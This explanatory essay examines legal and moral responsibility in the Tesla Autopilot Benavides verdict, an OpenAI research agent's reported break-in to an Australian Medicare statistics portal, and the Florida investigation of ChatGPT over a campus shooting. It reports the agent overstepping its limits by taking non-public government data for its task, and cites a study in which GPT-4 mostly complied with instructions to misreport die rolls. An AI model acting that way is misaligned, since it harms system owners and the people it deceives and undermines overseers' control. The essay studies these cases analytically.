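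This reply is strong on braking but weaker on the other two features, because General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, since 2017. Still, one of the plaintiffs' experts admitted that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The best argument for geofencing is that someone who has to steer has more reason to watch the road. Nobody can know whether McGee would have watched it if he had been steering, and his lawyerly admissions after the crash don't settle the question.

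### The verdict in dollars

The jury set compensatory damages for the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Of this, $59 million was for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
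| Compensatory damages | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| McGee's 67 percent | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33 percent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | | | $200 million |

Tesla therefore owes about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

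In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

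Even if Tesla loses on liability, the appeals court could reduce the punitive damages. The states want the court to cap them at three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, or about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages instead, it would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. So the jury's division of fault could affect the punitive damages too, although the jurors were only dividing the compensation.

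### Who pays the driver's share?

The rule of comparative fault divides damages among parties by their percentage of fault. Under Florida's version (Florida Senate, *Comparative fault*, 2025), each liable party pays only its own percentage. A defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to someone who isn't a party to the case, as Tesla did with McGee, but must prove that person's fault. Each percentage point the jury assigned to McGee instead of Tesla saved Tesla $1.29 million.

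The plaintiffs can't collect McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla. For that share, they have only what he paid in the settlement, and few drivers could pay anything close to $86.4 million. If he settled for less than his share, the plaintiffs bear the difference, although nobody thinks they did anything wrong.

European law puts this risk on the manufacturer through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) explains. If a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the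 third party under national law.

In a European version of this case, Benavides's family and Angulo could claim their full compensation from Tesla if they proved that a defect helped cause the crash. A court might still have to decide how careless McGee was, but only to divide the cost between him and Tesla. The total would probably be far lower than in Florida, because national law sets the compensation for grief and pain, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

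The EU's 1985 directive already contained the rule on third parties, and the revision makes clear that software counts as a product. The revision also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. That could matter a great deal to someone injured by a driving system who can't inspect its code.

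Tesla objected to the verdict on the grounds that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". That objection is even stronger against the European rule, under which a manufacturer responsible for a small part of an accident may have to pay for all of it. But someone has to bear the loss when the driver can't pay. A manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost across everyone who buys its cars, which a person standing beside a parked car can't do. Since the manufacturer pays only if its product was defective, the European rule seems fairer for bystanders.

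### Can the shares be calculated?

Because so much money depends on the percentages in Florida, a way to calculate them would be useful. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of causal responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They start from the ordinary test for a cause, whether the outcome would have been different if the party had acted differently. Some causes fail this test because something else would have produced the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other things that would have to change for the party's act to make the difference. If that number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

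Under this formula, if a motion passes by six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have defeated it by switching sides, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it passes by eleven to nothing, five others would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the crash happens only if the driver and the system both fail to brake. Either could have prevented it alone, so k is 0 and the score is 1 for both.

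Suppose instead that the car can stop in time only if the driver brakes and the system adds extra force. Either failure is now enough to cause a crash. If both fail, correcting one failure prevents the crash only if the other is corrected too. So k is 1 for both the driver and the system, and each scores 1/2.

Neither model produces the 67–33 split. The scores add up to 2 in the first model and 1 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A court that divided damages in proportion to the scores would assign half to each party under either model.

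A more detailed model can produce the jury's numbers. The parties disputed whether McGee's pressure on the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. Suppose it had, and that it would have disabled better brakes too. McGee could have avoided the crash just by looking up, so he still scores 1. Better brakes would have made a difference only if he had also taken his foot off the pedal, so k is 1 for Tesla's design and Tesla scores 1/2. Dividing the damages in proportion to these scores assigns 67 percent to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla.

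This is a coincidence, and neither side would welcome it. In that model, better brakes would have changed nothing on the night of the crash, so a court applying the ordinary test for causation should not hold Tesla liable for the braking design. The result also depends on which details the modeller includes. If two other things had to change before better brakes made a difference, Tesla would score 1/3 and its share would fall to 25 percent. Geofencing would need a different model because it would have taken effect long before McGee reached the junction.

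### What the jury was measuring

Florida's standard jury instructions help explain why causal scores don't match the verdict. Jurors first decide whether each party's negligence or defective product was a "legal cause" of the injury, meaning that it contributed substantially and that the injury would not have happened without it. In the simple model where driver and system both had to fail, McGee and Tesla pass this test equally. Jurors assign percentages of fault only after this step.

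Under those instructions, jurors once had to state what percentage of the total fault "was caused by" each party. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Florida approved new wording in *In re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases*, because it was unclear how anyone could cause fault. Jurors now write down the percentage "you apportion to each of them". The new wording describes their task more accurately but doesn't explain how to choose the percentages.

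In its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, suggests two factors for dividing fault. One is how strongly each party's conduct was connected to the harm. The other is the nature of the conduct, including whether the party knew about the risk or was indifferent to it. Once a jury following this advice knows that both parties contributed to the harm, it mostly compares how badly they behaved.

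On that comparison, assigning 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla is defensible. McGee had 11 seconds in which a glance would have prevented the crash, he had recently received a message that the cruise control would not brake, and he knew that stopping at signs was his responsibility. Even the plaintiffs agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla's opportunities came earlier, when it decided where Autopilot would work and what would happen to drivers who kept ignoring its warnings. Another jury could reasonably have divided the fault equally on the same evidence.

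The comparison is difficult because the claims against Tesla were based on strict liability, which depends on the condition of the product and not on anyone's carelessness. Jurors therefore had to weigh the driver's carelessness against a defect in the car. Because of this difficulty, Florida's instructions suggest that "responsibility" may be a better word than "negligence" in such cases. It is a better word, but it is also vaguer because it has five senses.

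Punitive damages do require serious fault. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports limits on such awards, says Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of conduct comparable to manslaughter. It argues that Tesla should pay none, partly because the jury found someone else mainly responsible. That reason relies on the pie model. If McGee had also been drunk, the jury would probably have given him a larger percentage of the fault, but Tesla's decisions about Autopilot would have been no better.

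The foundation's better argument is that the jurors made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, and the strict liability verdict doesn't establish that Tesla was careless. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla calls a materially identical record. Tesla also thinks that evidence about missing crash data turned the jurors against it. Before the trial, the court had found no bad faith in Tesla's handling of the data, but, according to Electrek, Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Hiding data after a crash would be a good reason to punish a company, but it wouldn't increase the car's share of responsibility for the crash.

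### What each party should have known

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what a party knows. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across all the situations the party thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

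*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), by Yahang Qi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Zhijing Jin, adapts this kind of reasoning to people working with AI. Their method represents the human's action, the AI's action and the outcome as variables in a causal model, with equations for how each depends on the others. Changing an action in the model shows whether the outcome would have been different. They also consider what each party could be expected to know, so that nobody escapes blame just by holding a convenient belief.

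Invented numbers for the crash show how much this matters. In the model where both driver and system must fail, if McGee was 90 percent sure that the car would brake for an obstacle, he thought looking away had a 10 percent chance of leading to a crash. His degree of blame is then 0.1. But the dashboard had just shown him a warning that the cruise control would not brake. If a sensible driver would have put the chance of the car stopping at 20 percent, McGee's degree of blame is 0.8 when judged by what he should have known.

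Tesla's degree of blame depends on how likely it should have thought a driver was to be looking away. If that chance is 5 percent for Tesla drivers in general, Tesla's degree of blame is 0.05, and its proportional share of the damages would be 6 percent. But Tesla's system had given this driver, McGee, 23 strikeouts. If Tesla should have put the chance at 30 percent for him, its share would be 27 percent. If we also judged McGee by his own belief instead of a sensible driver's, Tesla's share would rise to 75 percent.

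A jury could use this method to see which facts matter, but not to find the right answer, because the result depends on probabilities the jury would have to guess. The strikeouts matter because they made McGee's inattention foreseeable. Tesla's publicity matters because it affects how much a sensible driver would have trusted the car. The dashboard message weakens McGee's excuse only if it was clear enough for someone in his position to understand.

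The calculation also favors Tesla because it covers one crash at a time. McGee made a single mistake, whereas Tesla chose the same design for every car it sold with the system, so a small chance of inattention on each trip was bound to produce crashes somewhere.

### How people blame drivers and their cars

Other habits may affect how jurors divide fault between a driver and a car. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

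Awad and colleagues warned that if jurors treat machines leniently whenever a human has also made a mistake, lawsuits may put too little pressure on manufacturers, and governments may have to set safety standards. This concern applies most to cars like McGee's, because a crash under a Level 2 system nearly always involves a driver who failed to intervene.

These experiments were run before driverless taxis became a common sight in some American cities, and most participants would have had little experience of sharing control with a car. Their attitude to carmakers may also have been less settled. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, compared a fully automated car with a human driver. By contrast with the earlier results, people blamed the automated car more overall, though they blamed both less when the situation was difficult.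 The earlier leniency toward the car seems to depend on having a human at the wheel to blame instead.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy, studied assistants that warn the driver but don't drive. Participants rated a driver and a warning system after an accident or a near miss. They gave the system some of the responsibility when it was powered by AI but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they described both kinds as mere tools. The AI got more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when he didn't. In the experiments on doctors and loan officers, an AI's involvement often increased the blame for the human, so an AI can evidently change how much people blame the human and also receive some blame itself.

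The Miami verdict only partly fits the prediction that juries will be lenient. The jurors assigned the driver the larger share of fault, but they also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. An experiment about a car or an AI leaves out things that probably influenced the jurors, such as Musk's statements and the record of strikeouts. Nobody knows what Tesla's share should have been, so we can't say whether 33 percent was too low.

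Replacing Autopilot with a person gives a rough check on the jury's division of fault. Imagine that McGee had hired a man to steer while he worked the pedals. The man sees the stop sign, the Tahoe and someone standing near it, and says nothing. Most people would surely give him more than a third of the responsibility. That might mean the jury was too easy on Tesla, but the man would also have understood what he saw, and there is no reason to think that Autopilot did. Tesla's fault was different from the man's but still serious, because it sold a car that could detect a pedestrian without warning the driver, if a warning was feasible in 2019.

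### The moral crumple zone

A person in McGee's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to a failing automated system can absorb the blame, even though he had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology, and the person gets hurt.

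One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had misread a situation that their instruments did not show correctly.

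In 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, was looking away. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

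McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone in some ways. His instruments hid nothing essential from him, he could see the road by looking up, and he was pressing the accelerator himself. Blaming him also did not protect the technology, since Tesla has to pay more than five times its share of the compensation. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that the verdict should warn Tesla that its "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries.

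Elish's idea still partly explains McGee's mistake. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. US safety regulators concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to disengage from driving because it did so much of the work and had weak checks on their attention. If a system makes inattention likely but depends on an attentive human to be safe, the human's failure is partly a failure of the design. This counts against the view that McGee was the sole cause, although it doesn't excuse him, since he had been reminded of his own habits 23 times.

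The crumple zone is much easier to see when the driver is the one hurt, and most fatal crashes involving Autopilot have killed the driver. In the first such case to reach trial, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Even if a jury does blame Tesla, the driver's family may recover nothing. Since 2023, Florida has barred recovery by anyone more than 50 percent at fault for their own injuries, and most other states have a similar rule.

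Suppose McGee had suffered Angulo's injuries in a crash today, and a jury had again assigned 67 percent of the fault to him and 33 percent to Tesla. He would get nothing from Tesla, even though Angulo's share of the compensation from Tesla for the same defect was $23.1 million. Under the EU's directive, a court could reduce or refuse McGee's compensation because of his own fault, but no fixed percentage would determine the result.

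## An AI agent given a goal: who answers for the steps it chooses?

George McGee was at the wheel when his Tesla crashed and could have prevented it by looking up. But someone who gives a task to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself, may be asleep when the agent does harm. The result depends on both the goal she chose and the steps the agent chose to reach it.

### The Medicare breach

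In June 2026 OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

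OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the email the next day in a routine sweep and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials first heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

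OpenAI called the incident unintentional, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government's press release described "a rogue AI agent", which makes it sound as if the agent had escaped from its owner. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the owner, telling OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

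People at OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August and could have phoned Canberra that day. No AI chose the delay, so those people are answerable for the four weeks before the email, whatever we conclude about the breach itself. The government also lost some time, although OpenAI could have reported its own break-in to a better address than a public inbox.

### Instructing a wrong, foreseeing it and leaving room for it

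Suppose a health economist wants an AI agent to find figures on hospital spending. If she tells it to break into a government database, she intends the break-in and is as much to blame as if she had done it herself. Criminal law can treat her as acting through an innocent agent, meaning someone or something without a guilty mind.

Suppose instead that she only asks for the most complete figures the agent can get, but last week it broke into a hospital's server to answer a similar request. She would rather it didn't do that again, but she foresees that it might and goes ahead. She is less to blame than if she had ordered the break-in, but only slightly less if she thought one very likely.

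If she makes the same request with no such history, she has only left room for the wrong. Every goal leaves room for some wrongful means, because nobody can list everything an agent must not do. People who ask a colleague for figures don't tell him not to commit burglary to get them. They rely on his conscience and his fear of prison, whereas the economist relies on the agent's training and on technical restrictions. She is to blame for leaving room only if she had reason to doubt these safeguards and could reasonably have added others.

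No public information suggests that anyone at OpenAI instructed the breach. But the company gave the agent a lot of latitude by running it without the usual safeguards where it could reach live government websites. There can be good reasons to run a model without those safeguards, such as finding out what it would do, but they are also reasons to keep it away from other people's computers.

It is harder to say what OpenAI foresaw. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If only one run in a hundred million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce twenty break-ins. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would break into this portal on this morning, but a company that runs agents billions of times can expect rare failures somewhere, just as Tesla could expect some of its drivers to look away. Philosophers who think general awareness of a risk is enough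 for blame will hold this against OpenAI. Those who side with Zimmerman would ask whether anyone at OpenAI had thought about break-ins in particular.

At that scale, perhaps nobody read the task before the agent started on it. Then there may be no one in the economist's position, and responsibility would rest with the company and the people who decided how it runs its agents. Live monitoring would also have changed what they knew. Once an agent has tried to get non-public data from one agency, anyone who sees the attempt and lets the agent continue is foreseeing a break-in, where before they had only left one possible.

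### Agents in law and agents in software

Lawyers have long dealt with people who pursue someone else's goals and choose how to do it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two people, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. If an assistant has authority to order paper for an office, the office has to pay for the paper.

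Vicarious liability goes further by making an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, although the company had instructed its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay because he was doing its business, though in a way it had forbidden. The company would have had a defence if he had taken the bus out for his own purposes.

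OpenAI's agent resembles this driver. It was collecting data for its task, not pursuing a project of its own. If it had been an employee, OpenAI would probably have to pay for any damage it caused, and a general instruction to obey the law would not have protected the company.

But the agent was not an employee, and the law applies to it only by analogy. Agency requires two persons who consent, and the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Vicarious liability also requires a wrong by the employee, such as a failure to take reasonable care. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so a court would have to imagine a human in its place. That is easy for a break-in but difficult for, say, share trading at a speed no human could match.

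Australian courts have been cautious about extending vicarious liability even to people who are not employees. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a Catholic diocese was not vicariously liable for sexual abuse by a priest, because the priest was not its employee. Australian courts are therefore unlikely to extend the doctrine to an AI agent.

The analogy also leaves unclear who the employer is. The developer trains the agent, but the user gives it work. A user could compare herself to a client who hires an independent contractor and is not usually liable for the contractor's wrongs. The question doesn't arise in the Medicare case, because OpenAI both developed the agent and ran it.

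The reasons for vicarious liability apply to AI agents better than its rules do. Like an employer, a company running agents profits from the work, can reduce the risk and can insure against what remains. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for AI on these grounds without treating an agent as an employee. Until they do, a victim can sue the company for its own negligence in supervising the agent, but has to prove that negligence.

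### Taking away an excuse

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger sued the airline after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this idea and ordered the airline to pay.

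California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, anyone sued in a civil case for harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people.

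AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone liable. A plaintiff still has to establish a legal basis for the claim. A company can no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. In practice these arguments can be nearly the same, but a court hearing the second will want to know what tests the company ran and what it learned from earlier incidents.

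AB 316 would be most useful against a defendant who instructed or foresaw a wrong and then blamed the AI. It would be much less useful against someone who only gave the agent discretion over its steps, because it does not address whether reasonable care required giving it less.

Australia is considering a law aimed at this gap. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by the prime minister's department. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the review also raises options for a "failure to prevent" offence, Bot Mutiny reports. So far these are only plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government also plans to set up a dedicated regulator and introduce "significant penalties", according to Information Age's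 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). New AI laws could begin in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery. A company commits it if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any manager wanted the bribe. A similar offence for AI would make it a crime for a company to leave an agent room to cause a forbidden result without adequate precautions. But the bribery offence requires an associate who committed a crime with the necessary intent, and an AI agent can't meet that requirement. Parliament would therefore have to define the forbidden result without referring to the agent's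 state of mind.

### Goals that invite cheating

A person can also deliberately leave an AI agent room to choose its steps. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a common task for measuring cheating. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported each result. They earned one US cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six.

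In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them, which they set up in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each possible roll. Others chose its training data from an honest set of reports, a partly dishonest set, or one of all sixes. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

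| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing the machine's training data | About 50% |
| By setting the machine a goal | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The last row somewhat exaggerates the difference, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as partly cheating. Still, between a third and a half of the people who set a goal cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can avoid telling the machine exactly how, because writing a rule like "if I roll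 a two, report a six" makes them face their own lie.

In this task a machine could raise profits only by misreporting, so turning the dial towards profit amounted to an instruction to lie. Researching medical spending is different, because an agent can do it well with public data. This difference suggests that someone who sets a vague goal is in effect ordering dishonesty if she knows the agent has no honest way to reach it. She should then get the same blame as if she had ordered it explicitly.

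In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the AI for more. When the instructions asked for maximum cheating, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and human agents 42 percent, although the humans could earn a bonus by complying. In a similar game about tax evasion, the figures were 61 and 26 percent.

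These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often, but the comparison still shows how much protection employers get from their employees' consciences without having to arrange it. Someone who replaces a human assistant with an AI loses that protection unless the developer or the user provides a substitute. When Köbis and colleagues added warnings, a general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. However, people can write a ban that specific only for wrongdoing they have already thought of.

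### Who looks like the cause?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how outside observers judge these arrangements. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a person instructing an AI, or an AI instructing a person, to make money. The instruction either specified hacking into bank accounts or left the method open, in which case the one carrying it out chose hacking. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 as a cause of the losses and for blame.

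| Instruction | Instructor: cause | Executor: cause | Instructor: blame | Executor: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells person to hack banks | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| Person tells AI to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells person to make money | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction included the hacking, participants saw the human as the main cause, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When it included only the goal, they saw whoever chose the means as the main cause, but they judged a human who did so more harshly than an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. That would explain why a human who obeys gets 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI.

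More surprisingly, a person who merely told an AI to make money received 50 points of blame. In another version, the AI also chose the goal itself, to gain power, and the person still received 49, so participants apparently weren't blaming the person for the goal. Perhaps they thought that anyone who uses a powerful AI should supervise it, and blamed the person for leaving it room to choose its own steps.

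Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party instead of a single slider, so participants could have blamed everyone fully. But when a new group read that the AI consisted of a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans, blame for the person who had asked it to make money fell from 50 to 28, even though the person had done exactly the same thing. Such judgements fit the pie model, and they give defendants a reason to describe an agent as a collection of parts.

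Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI that did the hacking. They may have been right to rate the user lower, if learning of the developer's negligence made the user's trust in the product seem more reasonable.

### Can responsibility run out?

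*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) offers a proof that in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. An acceptable division must satisfy four axioms. Nobody is responsible for an outcome they didn't help cause (Attributability). Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome (the Foreseeability Bound). At least one share is more than trivial (Non-Vacuity). The shares add up to 100 percent (Completeness).

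The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents respond to each other in a feedback loop. It measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, which are roughly the share of its behaviour that falls outside what its supervisor would approve and the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot know. If these are 0.8 and 0.75, its autonomy is 0.6. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the loop then has some outcomes that nobody in it, including the AI, can foresee with a probability above 1 − 0.6, or 0.4.

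In a loop of one person and one such agent, the Foreseeability Bound means each can bear at most 40 percent of the responsibility. Attributability rules out holding anyone else responsible, because only members of the loop affect these outcomes. The shares therefore add up to at most 80 percent, but Completeness requires them to total 100 percent.

If the smallest loop has *n* members and every AI in it has autonomy of at least *A*, the shares can't exceed *n*(1 − *A*). This is less than 1 whenever *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Extra audits don't help unless they make the agent more predictable or keep it closer to what its supervisor would approve, which in this model means reducing its autonomy.

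The theorem applies only when there is a feedback loop, so it has little bearing on the Medicare breach if, as seems likely, the agent received a task and then worked alone. It is more relevant to collaborations, such as when the loan officer and the AI adviser revised the baker's terms together.

These shares include the AI's. If an AI can't bear responsibility, the person in the example can still bear only 40 percent, and nobody bears the other 60. With one person in the loop, any AI autonomy above zero would then leave a responsibility gap. Most philosophers would not assign the AI a share, so the theorem is in this respect more optimistic than their view.

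Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up an axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as some Ubuntu and Confucian traditions might allow. But they also assume that people who have no effect on an outcome can't foresee it. The Foreseeability Bound would then still give outsiders a share of zero, so changing Attributability alone doesn't seem to be enough.

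Blomberg and Hindriks would presumably drop Completeness, which is the pie model in mathematical form. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that requiring a smaller total, say 50 percent, only raises the level of autonomy at which the problem begins. That doesn't answer a critic who denies there is any total to reach. Tibebu and Shemtaga also appeal to the rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full damages from any one of several defendants. This rule seems to favour the critic, since each defendant can owe the whole sum rather than a share of it.

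The Foreseeability Bound is the weakest of the four. A man who fires a gun for fun, knowing there is a one-in-ten chance of killing someone, bears more than a tenth of the responsibility if somebody dies. Courts usually treat foreseeability as a threshold. If a reasonable person would have seen the danger and taken precautions, a careless defendant can be fully liable, however unlikely the accident was. An employer can be vicariously liable without having foreseen anything.

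The proof also has a problem in inferring that an outcome is unforeseeable because the agent is unpredictable. A beginner playing against a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. Similarly, a company may have no idea which steps its agent will choose and still have good reason to expect that an agent with few restrictions will eventually do something it shouldn't.

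## The Florida State University shooting: can a chatbot or its maker be an accomplice?

OpenAI's agent took the harmful steps itself when it broke into the Medicare portal. A chatbot can also contribute to a wrong that a person commits. Florida is investigating whether OpenAI was complicit in a mass shooting, because the accused man had talked to ChatGPT beforehand.

### Allegations and replies

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, with murder and attempted murder, and plan to seek the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that his trial will not start until June 2027.

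Prosecutors have reviewed Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Shortly before the attack, he asked about the campus, media coverage and how Florida punishes school shooters, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

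OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, as Schneider (2026) reports in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*.

In June Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The complaint accuses them of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Its ten claims include gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop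 calling it safe*).

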